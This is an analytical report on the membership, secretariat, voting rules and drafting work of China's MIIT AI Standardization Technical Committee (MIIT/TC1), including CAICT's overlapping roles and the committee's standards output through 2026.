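# Membership, secretariat and working structure of China's MIIT AI Standardization Technical Committee

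## What the committee is and the rules it works under

The AI Standardization Technical Committee of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) writes technical standards for the Chinese AI industry. These are written specifications that many companies can follow, such as how to test a large language model or describe the quality of a dataset. The ministry founded the committee in late 2024 with 41 members from companies, universities and research institutes, and numbered it MIIT/TC1. It was the first committee of its kind under the ministry, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024).

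Other committees soon followed. In *2025年工业和信息化标准工作要点* (2025), its list of standards priorities for that year, MIIT planned at least five new standards bodies for emerging and future industries. By March 2026 the numbering had reached MIIT/TC9, a 71-member committee for green and low-carbon standards, according to *MIIT Establishes Green and Low-Carbon Standardization Technical Committee* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. Early the same year the ministry invited comments on eleven more committees, in fields from machine tools to pharmaceuticals, according to SESEC's *MIIT Call for Comments on 11 New Standardization Technical Committees* (2026). Several of the rules these later committees share with the first one became public only in the later committees' paperwork.

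MIIT oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and the software industry, and issues sector standards for them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, hosts the AI committee's secretariat, which runs the committee's daily work. Another MIIT research institute, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), hosts the secretariat of a different body, the subcommittee that writes China's national AI standards. CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* surveys the field.

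### National, sector and association standards

China classifies its standards mainly by who issues them. The National Radio and Television Administration's *广播电视和网络视听标准化管理办法* gives the usual list: national, sector, local, association and company standards. The AI committee writes sector standards, which fall between national and association standards.

The national standards administration issues national standards, which apply across the country. Under *国家标准管理办法* (2022), a regulation of the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), they may cover shared technical terms, general test methods and requirements that set the direction for a whole industry. The regulation requires a mandatory standard where health, life and property, national security or environmental safety is at stake, or where the basic needs of economic and social management call for one. All other national standards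 are "recommended" (推荐性), so a company may choose whether to follow them.

The ministry in charge of an industry issues its sector standards. SAMR's *行业标准管理办法* (2023), in force since 1 June 2024, defines a sector standard as a technical requirement that needs to be uniform within one industry nationwide and has no recommended national standard. Sector standards are also recommended, unless a law, an administrative regulation or a State Council decision provides otherwise. For example, the National Energy Administration's *能源标准化管理办法* (2019) has a class of mandatory sector standards for engineering construction. MIIT's plan for the AI committee has no such mandatory class, so the committee's standards will probably be voluntary.

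Association standards are voluntary standards issued by industry bodies. Members adopt them by agreement, or anyone may use them on the association's terms. In *工信部拟筹建人工智能标准化技术委员会* (2024), a newsletter issue, the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA) reported authorising a CAICT institute to test companies against an association standard for running databases. An information company of the Shanghai stock exchange passed in the first batch, at level four, and received a certificate. No law requires such a certificate, but customers can ask for one, including in tenders.

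With sector standards a ministry has less freedom. Under the SAMR regulation it may not use them to lay down:

- professional or company qualifications,
- licensing, certification, approval or registration,
- rankings and compliance awards,
- which authority supervises whom, and with what duties.

It also may not use a sector standard to obstruct the free movement of goods and services or to restrict competition. So the AI committee can define a test for a large model and the score that counts as good, but it cannot use the same document to make that score a condition for a licence or to name the office that will inspect. Such rules would have to come from a law or regulation made elsewhere.

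The regulation also limits what sector standards can cover. A ministry should not write one where a recommended national standard already exists, for general products and services, for requirements that cut across ministries or industries, or for the internal work of government departments. Two of these limits especially affect AI. Hospitals, banks and factories all use AI, so many of the requirements one might standardise cut across industries. And once the national subcommittee has finished a recommended standard on a subject, MIIT/TC1 should not write its own. The ministry can most safely write standards for AI products of the industries it oversees, such as computing hardware, software platforms and models.

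### From the plan to the first meeting

The ministry published its preparatory plan for comment on 1 July 2024, according to CCSA. A broader document, MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), dated 5 June, appeared on the central government's website the next day. The ministry issued it with the internet regulator, the economic planning commission and the national standards administration. The *Guidelines* divide AI standards into seven parts: general foundations, supporting hardware and data, key technologies, products and services, the use of AI in manufacturing, its use in other industries, and safety and governance.

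They also set targets for 2026: more than 50 new national and sector standards, more than 1,000 companies taking part in promoting and applying standards, and Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards. Press reports on the committee, including Feng's *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent execs among Big Tech members on new China AI standards committee*, often mention the figure of 50. That target counts national and sector standards together and was not set for MIIT/TC1 alone. The four bodies also stated the principle that standards work should make "enterprises the mainstay" and follow the market.

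MIIT's preparatory plan, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, states that the ministry planned to invite an authoritative expert as chair and experts from research institutes as vice-chairs. Companies would be ordinary members, alongside research institutes, universities, associations and third-party organisations. CAICT would host the secretariat and provide its working conditions and funding.

The ministry gave the committee three tasks for the period after its founding. The first was to prioritise the industry's most urgent needs, focusing on large models. The second was to train companies in the standards, together with industry alliances and local governments, and to steer them towards compliance in research, production and management. Voluntary standards gain influence in practice through this kind of work. The third was to take part in international standard-setting and incorporate international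 standards into Chinese ones.

The founding notice bears the date of 22 November 2024, and the ministry published it on 13 December. Most coverage went to the members, who included executives of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, as in TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024). The scope drew less attention, although it had changed since July. The fullest English version is in ChainCatcher's *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has established a Standardization Technical Committee* (2024), and MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024) gives nearly the same list. Set against the plan, it looks like this:

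| Work area in the plan | Subjects in the plan (July 2024) | Subjects in the notice (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| General foundations | Terms and definitions; evaluation and testing; reference architecture; operation and maintenance | Evaluation and testing; operation and maintenance |
| Basic support | Datasets; basic hardware; software platforms | Datasets; basic hardware; software platforms |
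| Algorithms and models | General foundation models; industry models | Large models |
| Operations management | Guides to applying large models; application maturity; application development management | Application maturity; application development management |
| Safety and governance | Identifying and preventing AI risk; safety governance; ethics of science and technology; data security; information security | AI risk |

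The ministry reduced the number of subjects from seventeen to nine without giving a public reason. The change could matter most in the safety row, where it is unclear whether the ministry dropped ethics, data security and information security or folded them into "AI risk".

The wording slightly favours the reading that the subjects were folded into broader terms. The notice clearly compresses the plan elsewhere, using "large models" to cover both kinds of model in the plan. In ChainCatcher's rendering, the list also opens with "such as", which leaves room for subjects it does not name. Data security and information security fit fairly easily under "AI risk". Ethics fits less well, since a standard for an ethics review board, for example, is about how an organisation makes decisions and only indirectly about risk.

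The ministry probably did remove terms and reference architecture, since no remaining item could plausibly contain them. Both are groundwork that every industry shares, and SAMR's regulation lists common technical terms first among the proper subjects of national standards. A wish to leave such subjects to national standards would explain the cut. The same wish might also have led the ministry to narrow the coverage of data security, which concerns every ministry, so it is not certain that data security was merely folded into another item.

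The committee held its first plenary session in Beijing on 27 December 2024. According to Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee*, the members approved a charter, detailed rules for the secretariat, a procedure for drafting and revising standards, and the work priorities for 2025. The charter, secretariat rules and drafting procedure do not appear to be public, so an outsider has to reconstruct how the committee works from the ministry's general rules for such bodies.

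### The ministry's rules for its committees

Those general rules are the Measures for the Administration of Professional Standardization Technical Committees of MIIT. The ministry released a first draft in August 2018. Its seven chapters covered, among other things, how a committee forms, how it organises itself and how the ministry supervises it, according to *MIIT Released MIIT Standardization Technical Committees Administrative Measures (Draft for Comments)*, a summary by USITO, which represents American technology companies in China. The European Chamber, a business association for European companies, asked for more detail in its *Comments on Management Measures of MIIT Standardisation Committee* (2018). It also asked the ministry to deal first with long-standing problems.

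SESEC reported that a second draft followed in October 2019, together with draft Measures on how MIIT makes sector standards, and that the ministry planned to publish both in 2020. MIIT has since treated the committee Measures as settled. Its plan for the green and low-carbon committee, *工业和信息化部绿色低碳标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, cites them by name as the basis for that committee's work and derives a list of tasks from them.

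Under that list, a committee proposes new standards and carries each one through drafting, consultation, technical review and submission for approval. It also reviews and revises existing standards, organises translations, compares Chinese standards with foreign ones, trains users and checks how companies apply the standards. It interprets standards only when the ministry asks, and does any other work the ministry assigns.

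The clearest account of who may join comes from a later committee on intelligent manufacturing. CESI, which hosts that committee's secretariat, called for experts on 16 July 2026, and SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Sector TC on Intelligent Manufacturing* (2026) summarises the terms. Candidates need an intermediate or senior professional title, or an equivalent post, in an organisation legally established in China, and their employer must nominate them. They also need five years' experience in intelligent manufacturing, a condition specific to that field. Nobody may sit on more than two of the ministry's technical committees at once. Since this limit concerns all MIIT committees and the call refers to the Measures for further conditions, it is reasonable to read the limit as applying to MIIT/TC1 as well.

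Members sit as individual experts, but each needs a nomination from the company or institute that employs them, which bears on how much influence industry has. The wording does not exclude Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, since they are also organisations legally established in China. It is unclear whether the ministry would accept their candidates.

Besides voting, members may propose standards, and they attend technical reviews and annual meetings. They also supervise the committee's leaders, its secretariat and the use of its funds. On paper, this supervision is a real check, because the host institute both funds and runs the secretariat. The ministry's plans for the AI committee and the green committee use the same sentence about funding and working conditions, which suggests that any host must provide them. Neither the 2026 call nor SESEC's summary of the 2019 drafts mentions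 subcommittees, so it remains unclear whether MIIT/TC1 could set any up.

The best public guide to the majority needed to pass a standard is the 2019 draft of the companion Measures on sector standards, which SESEC (2019) summarised. The draft requires at least three quarters of all members to take part in examining a standard. The standard passes if two thirds vote in favour and no more than one quarter vote against. The ministry may have changed these figures since.

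With 41 members, the first condition requires 31 to take part. SESEC's summary does not specify whether the other two fractions refer to all members or only to those voting. If they refer to all members, a standard needs 28 votes in favour, and 11 votes against will block it. If they refer to those voting, and only the minimum of 31 take part, 21 votes are enough to pass it and 8 are enough to block it. Eleven members could also block a standard by staying away, since the meeting would then be one short of its quorum.

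SESEC also describes an examination by at least 15 representatives of manufacturers, operators, users, consumers and others, with the same two-thirds threshold. The secretariat picks the representatives and should avoid people from the drafters' institutions. It is unclear from the summary how this examination relates to the full committee's vote.

Under the same draft, a standard needs the ministry's approval even after a unanimous vote. The ministry decides before the vote which projects go ahead. After the vote, it examines the text again, posts it for 30 days of public comment, and issues the standard only if all objections have been resolved.

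## The 41 members and their leaders

The ministry attached the full list of the committee's 41 members, in Chinese, to its notice of 13 December 2024, as MLex noted. News reports named only some of them, together identifying 13 companies and two universities with seats. Companies therefore hold at least 13 of the 41 seats, or about 32%. Their share may well be higher, since the reports don't identify who holds up to 26 of the seats.

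### The seats that press reports identify

Feng named twelve of the companies and both universities, and TechNode added the robot maker Unitree. Counting one seat for each institution gives the following minimum figures:

| Type of institution | Named in the press | Seats | Share of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime, iFlyTek, Ant Group, Moore Threads, Unitree | 9 | 22% |
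| State-owned companies | China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, Changan Automobile | 4 | 10% |
| Universities | Peking University, Tsinghua University | 2 | 5% |
| Not identified | – | 26 | 63% |

Companies need 21 seats for a majority, so eight of the 26 unidentified seats would be enough, and it is quite possible that they hold that many. But companies probably make up a smaller share of the unidentified seats than of the identified ones, because reporters tend to name famous companies before research institutes. For example, MLex's summary of the notice mentions experts from research institutes, but no report names an institute. The preparatory plan also included places for associations and third-party organisations. If the ministry kept to it, those members are among the 26 too.

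If the voting fractions in the ministry's 2019 draft rules refer to all members, the 13 companies could block a standard by voting together, but would need 15 more votes to pass one. Many of them compete with each other, so they may rarely vote together.

The four state-owned companies may also see some questions differently from the other nine, because the government ultimately controls them and their experts may be more willing to follow the ministry's wishes. A count of company seats therefore somewhat overstates the share held by private business.

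### What the company members do

Press reports give the jobs of four company members as of December 2024:

- Ma Yanjun was general manager of Baidu's AI technology ecosystem.
- Zhu Hongru was vice-president of standardisation operations at Alibaba's cloud unit.
- Jiang Jie was a vice-president of Tencent and oversaw its AI Lab.
- You Fang was director of Huawei's standardisation department.

Zhu and You are standards managers. People in such posts usually know the procedures well and follow many standards bodies, so they can spot early when a draft would help or hurt their company. Jiang ran a research laboratory and could better judge whether a proposed test measures anything useful. Ma's job was closer to the product side. In Chinese technology companies, "ecosystem" usually refers to the outside developers and partner firms that build on a company's technology. Common standards can make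 it easier or harder for them to switch to a competitor.

Alibaba and Huawei thus sent specialists in standards, while Baidu and Tencent sent people who ran parts of their AI businesses. The reports do not list the posts of the experts from the other nine companies, and four people are too few to show which kind of expert is more common on the committee.

The companies cover most of the AI industry. The Chinese text of the 2024 *Guidelines*, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), divides the AI supply chain into four layers. Several of the companies work in more than one, but their best-known businesses fit the layers roughly as follows:

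| Layer | What it covers | Companies with a seat |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Computing power, algorithms and data | Moore Threads, Huawei, Alibaba, the three telecom carriers |
| Framework | Deep-learning frameworks and tools for building models | Baidu, Huawei |
| Model | Large models and related products | Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime, iFlyTek |
| Application | Use of AI in particular industries | Ant Group (finance), Changan (cars), Unitree (robots) |

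The model layer has the most private companies, which fits the ministry's instruction to focus on large models. As a result, companies vote on tests that their own products will have to take. Depending on what it measures, a standard for evaluating large models could favour a developer whose model is strong in Chinese or one whose model is cheap to run. Competing developers on the committee have good reason to watch for this, which gives some protection against a test written for one company, but they have less reason to object to a test that is too easy for all of them.

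Customers could object to that, but few of the 13 companies mainly buy AI. Changan is the clearest example, while the carriers and Ant Group both buy and sell it. The reports name no hospital or bank, and no company that mainly supplies datasets, although datasets are among the committee's subjects. The unidentified members could include any of these.

### Seats that remain uncertain

The press names do not settle whether several other important organisations have seats. These include CESI, the institute behind the national AI subcommittee, and four developers of large models: ByteDance, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. No report mentions any of them as a member, but none of the reports claims to be complete, and their selections differ widely:

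- The Reuters report by Mo named only Baidu and Peking University.
- MLex named eight companies, including the three carriers.
- TechNode named ten companies but left out the carriers.
- Feng named twelve but left out Unitree.

Feng's article omits Unitree, which had a seat, so a company missing from a press report may still be a member. The reports may have left out DeepSeek because it became widely known outside the industry only in January 2025, after they appeared. ByteDance was already famous, so its absence from every report is more surprising. That is still weak evidence that it had no seat, since a reporter who has listed Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent may see no need to name another large technology company.

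CESI may have a seat on the AI committee. SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) names a CESI expert as a deputy secretary-general of the ministry's humanoid robot committee. A different organisation hosts that committee's secretariat, so the ministry is willing to seat CESI on committees that CESI does not run. A seat on the AI committee would also help the ministry avoid overlap with national standards. But CAICT and CESI are in some respects competitors in AI standards, so CESI's membership cannot be assumed.

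All 13 companies named in the press are Chinese. On the humanoid robot committee, every company member is from a Chinese-owned firm, according to SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. A foreign-owned company on the AI committee would therefore be unusual, but the ministry's published membership conditions do not seem to forbid it.

Companies' own announcements can mislead about who holds the 41 seats, because many organisations call themselves members of MIIT/TC1 without holding one. In Chinese, the 41 experts are *weiyuan* (委员), while an organisation that joins the committee's work is a *chengyuan danwei* (成员单位), or member organisation. The committee had over 1,000 member organisations by April 2026, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization*.

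For example, *【喜报】深圳市物联网产业协会正式成为工信部人工智能标准化技术委员会（MIIT/TC1）成员单位* (榴莲, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen Internet of Things Industry Association was admitted in September 2026. The announcement mentions official qualification and a voice in building the country's AI standards, but the place it describes is in a working group. If DeepSeek or a foreign company announced that it had "joined" the committee, that would most likely also mean a place in a working group.

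### The chairman, vice-chairs and adviser

The preparatory plan called for an "authoritative expert" (权威专家) as chair, research institutes as vice-chairs, and companies only as ordinary members. The chairman is Zheng Zhiming, an academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*. "Academician" is a high national honour for scientists and does not mean that Zheng works at the academy. His appointment fits the plan, although "authoritative expert" could also have covered an official or a company's chief scientist. By choosing an academic, the ministry avoided giving one company's expert the chair while rival companies sat as ordinary members. Reports on the committee's founding do not name a chairman, so it is unclear whether Zheng has held the post from the start.

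Neither these reports nor SESEC's accounts of later meetings name the vice-chairs, so it is unclear whether the ministry kept these posts for research institutes. Feng and TechNode describe the executives from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei only as members, as expected under the plan. But neither article mentions any of the committee's officers, so both could easily have missed a company vice-chair.

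When the ministry founded the humanoid robot committee in December 2025, it gave four of the five vice-chair posts to company representatives, including Wang Xingxing of Unitree, so it has no general objection to vice-chairs from companies. It appointed its chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, as chair. If the ministry followed its plan for the AI committee, Unitree ranks higher on the robot committee than any company does on the AI committee.

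How much this would matter depends on what the vice-chairs do. They may set agendas or settle disputes between drafters, or the title may be largely honorary. The charter presumably spells out their powers, but it appears to be unpublished. The available summaries of the ministry's general rules do not mention an extra vote for the chairman or vice-chairs, so a company without such a post would probably lose influence over the agenda but not voting power.

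The ministry can also direct the committee without holding the chair. According to SESEC, Xie attended the AI committee's meeting on 31 December 2025 as a guest and told it to clarify its new tasks and to make its standards work "fast, superior, and strong". The members have good reason to follow such instructions, since the ministry decides which projects go ahead and which standards to issue.

SESEC's account of the same meeting also lists an adviser, Wen Ku, who chairs CCSA. The preparatory plan did not mention an adviser. It is unclear whether Wen has a vote or counts among the 41 members.

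Wen's two positions connect the committee with an industry association that has its own AI committee, CCSA/TC602. In July 2025 he spoke at a joint event of the two committees and, according to SESEC, described their cooperation as close, with a coordinated first review of standards and a clear division of responsibilities. SESEC identified him only as chairman of CCSA, so he may have become adviser later that year, or SESEC may have left out the title. The adviser's post gives the head of an industry association a place near the top of the committee, even if companies hold no vice-chairs.

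### Changes since 2024

It is unclear whether the ministry has replaced any of the 41 members since the committee's founding. In April 2026, SESEC reported new figures for the committee's member organisations and standards but did not mention the seats.

Some turnover would be normal, since executives at technology companies often change jobs. It is unclear from the published summaries of the rules whether a member who moves from Tencent to a competitor, for example, keeps the seat, or whether Tencent, as the nominating employer, may propose a successor. If members keep their seats when they change employers, the balance between companies could shift without any new appointment.

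For other committees, the ministry announces such changes in advance. MIIT's *关于公开征求全国汽车标准化技术委员会发动机等2个分技术委员会委员调整意见的公示* (2026) invites comments on proposed membership changes to the engine and filter subcommittees of the national automotive committee. The public had 30 days to object, from 27 November to 26 December 2026, and the ministry attached a table of the changes for each subcommittee.

In the same week, MIIT opened a similar 30-day consultation on the first members of its new machine tool committee. In the notice, MIIT calls them "first-term members" (第一届委员), which suggests that its committees serve fixed terms and that the ministry reconsiders the whole membership when a term ends. If the AI committee works the same way, its next full member list may come with its second term.

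## The secretariat, the working groups and the path of a draft standard

### CAICT as host

As host of the secretariat, CAICT in practice provides the committee's staff, offices and money. The ministry's preparatory plan does not set a budget or number of staff.

Wei Kai of CAICT is the secretary-general. Wang Yuntao, who probably also works for CAICT, directs the secretariat's office. SESEC gives their committee posts but not their ranks at CAICT.

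Outside the committee, Wei and John Higgins of an international association for AI governance led work on a survey of AI standards worldwide, *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025). The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published the survey. Contributors came from at least seven of the 13 companies known to have seats on the committee, including Baidu, Huawei and SenseTime. SESEC, the committee's main European observer, also contributed an expert, so it has worked with the committee's secretary-general.

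The secretariat's leaders were prominent at the committee's second plenary meeting of 2025, held in Beijing on 31 December. Wei reported on the year's work, and Wang presented a research report that proposes directions for future standards. The committee also released three tools:

- a database of over 840 international and 200 Chinese AI standards,
- a database of more than 1,200 AI terms from published standards,
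- an AI agent that checks draft standards for missing elements and generates a list of corrections.

The agent could save drafters a lot of routine work. It could also make drafts more alike, since whoever configures it decides what a complete standard should contain.

More than 500 people attended the meeting, about twelve times the number of committee members, so most attendees had no vote. The event was probably more for reporting and publicity than for deciding on individual standards. The first plenary of 2025 may have been part of the committee's "Standard Week" in mid-July.

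### Member organisations and working groups

Most companies take part through the working groups. They can help draft standards, but only the 41 committee members vote on them. The committee had over 800 member organisations at the end of 2025 and over 1,000 by April 2026, which suggests that it is not very selective about who joins.

The Shenzhen Internet of Things Industry Association joined in September 2026. According to 榴莲, it had already published 30 association standards, two of which later became local standards in Shenzhen. Organisations like this can bring existing text that a working group could adapt.

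The committee had eight working groups at the end of 2025 and still had eight in April 2026. Their names, scopes and lead organisations do not appear to be public. At the December plenary, each group reported on its work in 2025 and its plans for 2026. By then, the committee had also prepared guidelines for standards in eleven areas, including the evaluation of large models, the joint design of hardware and software, and AI engineering.

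It is also unclear whether one of the groups handles safety or risk. In April 2026, Wei listed safety governance among the committee's main areas, according to SESEC, so at least one group probably does. The ministry's own plans include several safety subjects:

- In November 2025 it invited comments on 325 planned sector standards, including one on sharing intelligence about AI security threats, according to GMT8Press' *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publicly solicits opinions* (2025).
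- A later batch included the secure use of the Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting AI models to outside tools and data, according to DoNews' *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026).

Neither report identifies the committee responsible, so some of these projects may belong to other bodies.

The working groups draft standards and give them a first review. Organisations simply join them, whereas a formal subcommittee in the Chinese system, such as the engine subcommittee of the national automotive committee, has its own appointed members. None of the available accounts suggests that a working group can adopt a standard by itself.

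The groups may operate like those of two other ministry committees. The quantum information committee appoints the heads and deputy heads of its working groups for five-year terms, according to Eastmoney's *工信部量子信息标委会任命各工作组组长、副组长* (2026). On the humanoid robot committee, one company can join several groups. Tianyi Digital Life, a subsidiary of China Telecom, announced in August 2026 that it had joined four, covering overall planning, brain-inspired and intelligent computing, complete robots, and applications (China.com, 2026).

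If the AI committee has similar rules, a large company could follow most of its drafts by joining most of the groups, but a small company with one standards specialist could not. The choice of group heads would matter too, because they would probably decide which comments to incorporate into a draft.

### From proposal to approval

A draft passes through roughly the following stages. The order of the early steps is partly inferred from the ministry's draft rules and SESEC's reports.

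| Stage | What companies can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Submit papers and suggest subjects | CCSA/TC602 and the committee |
| Proposal | Propose a standard and offer to draft it | A working group, then the ministry |
| Drafting | Write text and comment on it | The drafting organisations and the working group |
| Committee vote | Vote, if one of their experts has a seat | The 41 members |
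| Final approval | Object during the public comment period | The ministry |

Much of the early research takes place in CCSA/TC602, the industry association's AI committee. It dates from March 2018, more than six years before the ministry's committee, and had 14 working groups by April 2026. Its vice-chair, Nan Xinsheng, described it as a "pre-standardization body", meaning that it studies a subject before anyone drafts a formal standard. It had just called for papers. Mature results are to support the ministry committee's sector standards or become CCSA association standards.

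If the ministry doesn't want a project, companies may still be able to publish the work as an association standard.

The two committees also coordinate their first review of standards, but SESEC does not describe the procedure. Most likely they review proposals together and agree which committee should take each one, which would prevent them from writing two standards on the same subject. It would also give an industry association some influence over which proposals reach the ministry.

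The ministry then decides which proposals become projects. Before finalising its plans, it posts them for comment, with a list of the organisations that will draft each standard. One draft plan, MIIT's *2025年第三批行业标准制修订计划（征求意见稿）* (2025), dates from March 2025, about three months after the committee was set up. It assigns the committee 32 projects, 27 on AI and five on humanoid robots. All the projects are for voluntary standards and are planned to take twelve months.

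CAICT is among the drafters of all 27 AI projects. It is listed first on 15 of them, and the organisation listed first usually leads the drafting. The Nanjing New Generation AI Institute is listed first on the other 12, with CAICT second on each. None of the 13 companies known to have seats on the committee is listed first on any project.

Companies are nevertheless present in large numbers:

| Organisation | Projects out of 27 | Known seat on the committee |
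|---|---|---|
| CAICT | 27 | No |
| Baidu | 18 | Yes |
| Huawei, including its cloud unit | 18 | Yes |
| Alibaba's cloud unit | 12 | Yes |
| ByteDance, through two subsidiaries | 3 | No |
| DeepSeek | 1 | No |
| Zhipu | 1 | No |
| Siemens' Chinese subsidiary | 1 | No |
| Tencent | 0 | Yes |

Having a seat on the committee is therefore separate from drafting standards. Tencent had a vote but was not due to draft any of these standards, while DeepSeek was due to help write one on the maturity of open-source models. Siemens was on a project about AI for quality inspection, so a foreign-owned company could take part in drafting, at least at this stage.

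The plan also includes many organisations that buy AI. The project on AI-based software development has 45 drafting organisations, among them the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and several other banks. This partly makes up for the small number of AI buyers among the known committee members. But a single bank has limited influence among so many drafters, and having so many probably strengthens the organisation that coordinates them.

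Two of the projects have no companies among their drafters. One defines the boundaries of the AI industry and the other sets out a method for identifying AI enterprises. CAICT was to write them with a Beijing technology centre, an AI society and an industry association. The ministry may have left companies out because they could have an interest in the result, for example if local governments used the definition to decide who gets subsidies. By April 2026 SESEC reported that standards on both subjects had been approved, about 13 months after the plan appeared, which is close to the twelve-month schedule.

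Other projects take longer. The same plan gave CESI a project on generating data for embodied intelligence (AI that controls a physical body such as a robot). The ministry approved a standard with almost the same title only in November 2026, after about 20 months, according to TMTPost's *工信部批准《人工智能 关键基础技术 具身智能数据生成系统技术要求》等274项行业标准*. The same batch included 273 other sector standards, in fields such as textiles and cars. With batches this large, ministry officials probably rely heavily on the committees for the technical content and concentrate on procedure, policy and conflicts with other standards.

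### What the committee has produced

At the December plenary, Wei gave figures for the committee's work as of 30 December 2025. In SESEC's English version they are:

| Stage | Standards |
|---|---|
| Passed working-group review | 88 |
| Pending ministry approval | 52 |
| Under research | 18 |
| Awaiting final approval | 22 |

The last three figures add up to 92, so they can't simply be a breakdown of the 88. Two of the categories also sound like the same stage, since the ministry gives the final approval.

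These two categories most likely refer to the ministry's two separate decisions. If so, 52 proposals were waiting for the ministry to accept them as projects, organisations were drafting 18 accepted ones, and 22 finished drafts were waiting for the ministry to issue them. The four extra standards might have begun as projects in another body before the committee existed, and so never passed through its working groups as proposals. The translation or the count could also be wrong, but no Chinese text seems to be available to check them against.

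The April 2026 figures fit this explanation fairly well. By then the ministry had issued 23 of the committee's standards, close to the 22 awaiting final approval in December. Another 261 were in early research or formally proposed as projects. This number is not comparable with the 52 in December, because it includes subjects that the committee and its partners had only started to study. Some of these will probably lead to association standards or to no standard.

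In August 2026, Xin Guobin, a vice-minister at MIIT, told a press conference that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards. Xinhua's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026) does not link this national count to any one committee. April's figure of 23 remains the latest for standards issued through MIIT/TC1.

### The embodied-intelligence benchmark

The standard for benchmark tests of embodied intelligence (project number 2024-1328T-YD) shows how drafting, international work and testing can overlap. The year in the number suggests that the project started before the committee began work, so the committee may have inherited it. At the plenary on 31 December 2025, the committee announced that the text was final and that the ministry would soon publish it.

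By then the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, had started a project for an international standard on the same subject. The project belongs to Study Group 21 of the union's standardisation arm. Other countries have not necessarily accepted the Chinese tests, and they can still change the text. If they keep most of it, Chinese companies would have a head start, because some have already taken the tests at home.

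CAICT's AI Institute ran the first round of these tests, under the name EAI Bench. It covered nine real-world scenarios, and six companies completed it. SESEC also mentions seven "ontology types", which is almost certainly a mistranslation of the Chinese word 本体. It can mean "ontology" in philosophy, but in robotics it means a robot's body, so the round probably included seven types of robot.

The companies took the tests before the ministry had published the standard. In April 2026 SESEC reported the recent release of China's first sector standard on embodied intelligence, which is probably this one. Early testing can reveal a scenario that is too easy or a score that nobody can reproduce. But the text was already final by the time the committee announced the results, so it is unclear whether the six companies' experience led to any changes.

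Responsibility for embodied intelligence has since moved, at least in part. Five days before the plenary, the ministry founded its humanoid robot committee, which writes and revises sector standards on the subject, according to SESEC. The Chinese Institute of Electronics hosts its secretariat. If the committee takes over the benchmark, CAICT may test robots against a standard that another institute maintains.

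### Several roles in one institute

For now, CAICT runs the secretariat, drafts standards and tests companies against at least one of them. This creates a conflict of interest, because an institute that gains income or reputation from testing has a reason to favour standards that require tests, especially tests that suit its own laboratory. Companies that expect CAICT to evaluate their products may also hesitate to oppose its drafts. The amount of money involved is unclear, since SESEC does not say whether the six robot companies paid.

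A safety standard on AI risk management raises the same concern. *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (宋, 2026) reports that CAICT wrote the standard with 22 universities, research institutes and companies, that the ministry approved it in July 2026, and that it took effect on 1 November. The article does not identify the committee responsible. The standard's number, YD/T 7173-2026, has the same telecommunications prefix as all 32 projects the ministry assigned to MIIT/TC1 in March 2025, but CCSA also prepares standards with this prefix.

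Under the standard, AI developers and users should sort risks into four levels, from low to severe. A small loss of property or reputation counts as low, while a leak of critical data or the shutdown of a key business counts as severe. The standard also calls for model audits that independently verify how a system runs and what it produces, with a channel for outside supervision. CAICT plans to run pilot projects for the standard in fields such as finance and medicine. If it also carried out the audits, they would still be independent of the companies being audited, but CAICT would be checking compliance with requirements it had largely written.

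Combining these roles has practical advantages. People who run tests know which requirements they can measure, and people who wrote a standard can explain what an unclear passage means. A separate testing body would need time to build the same knowledge, and an AI standard can be out of date within a year or two.

Several checks limit what CAICT can do on its own. The ministry decides on each project and each finished standard, but CAICT belongs to the ministry, so the officials who judge its work know it. Committee members can vote a draft down, though competing companies have less reason to do so if a test merely creates more work for CAICT.

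Publication also helps, because anyone who read the March 2025 plan could see that CAICT was a drafter of all 27 AI projects and could object before the ministry approved them. The legal limits on sector standards would make it hard for a standard to reserve the testing for CAICT. Other laboratories should be able to offer the same tests once the text is public, though customers may trust CAICT's results more because of its position.

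How well the members supervise the secretariat depends partly on who chose them. According to MIIT's notice of November 2026, "relevant organisations" (相关单位) drew up the proposal for the new machine tool committee. The notice does not name them, but the future host of the secretariat would be an obvious candidate. If CAICT similarly helped to pick the 41 members in 2024, it had a say in who would supervise it.

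The most direct safeguard would be a rule separating CAICT's testing staff from the people who manage the drafts. The committee's unpublished secretariat rules may contain such a rule.

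## Other Chinese committees that write AI standards

The nearest counterpart to MIIT/TC1 is SAC/TC28/SC42, the subcommittee that writes China's national AI standards. It is part of SAC/TC28, the national standards administration (SAC) committee that covers information technology as a whole. MIIT also has a humanoid robot committee, MIIT/TC08.

| Committee | Chair | Secretariat | Seats | Company seats |
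|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT/TC1 (AI) | Zheng Zhiming, an academic | CAICT | 41 | At least 13 (32%) |
| SAC/TC28/SC42 (AI) | Lin Ning, formerly of CESI, in 2020; now unclear | CESI | 48 in 2020, 62 in 2025 | Not public |
| SAC/TC28 (information technology) | Xiong Jijun, vice-minister at MIIT | CESI | 114 | 54 (47%) |
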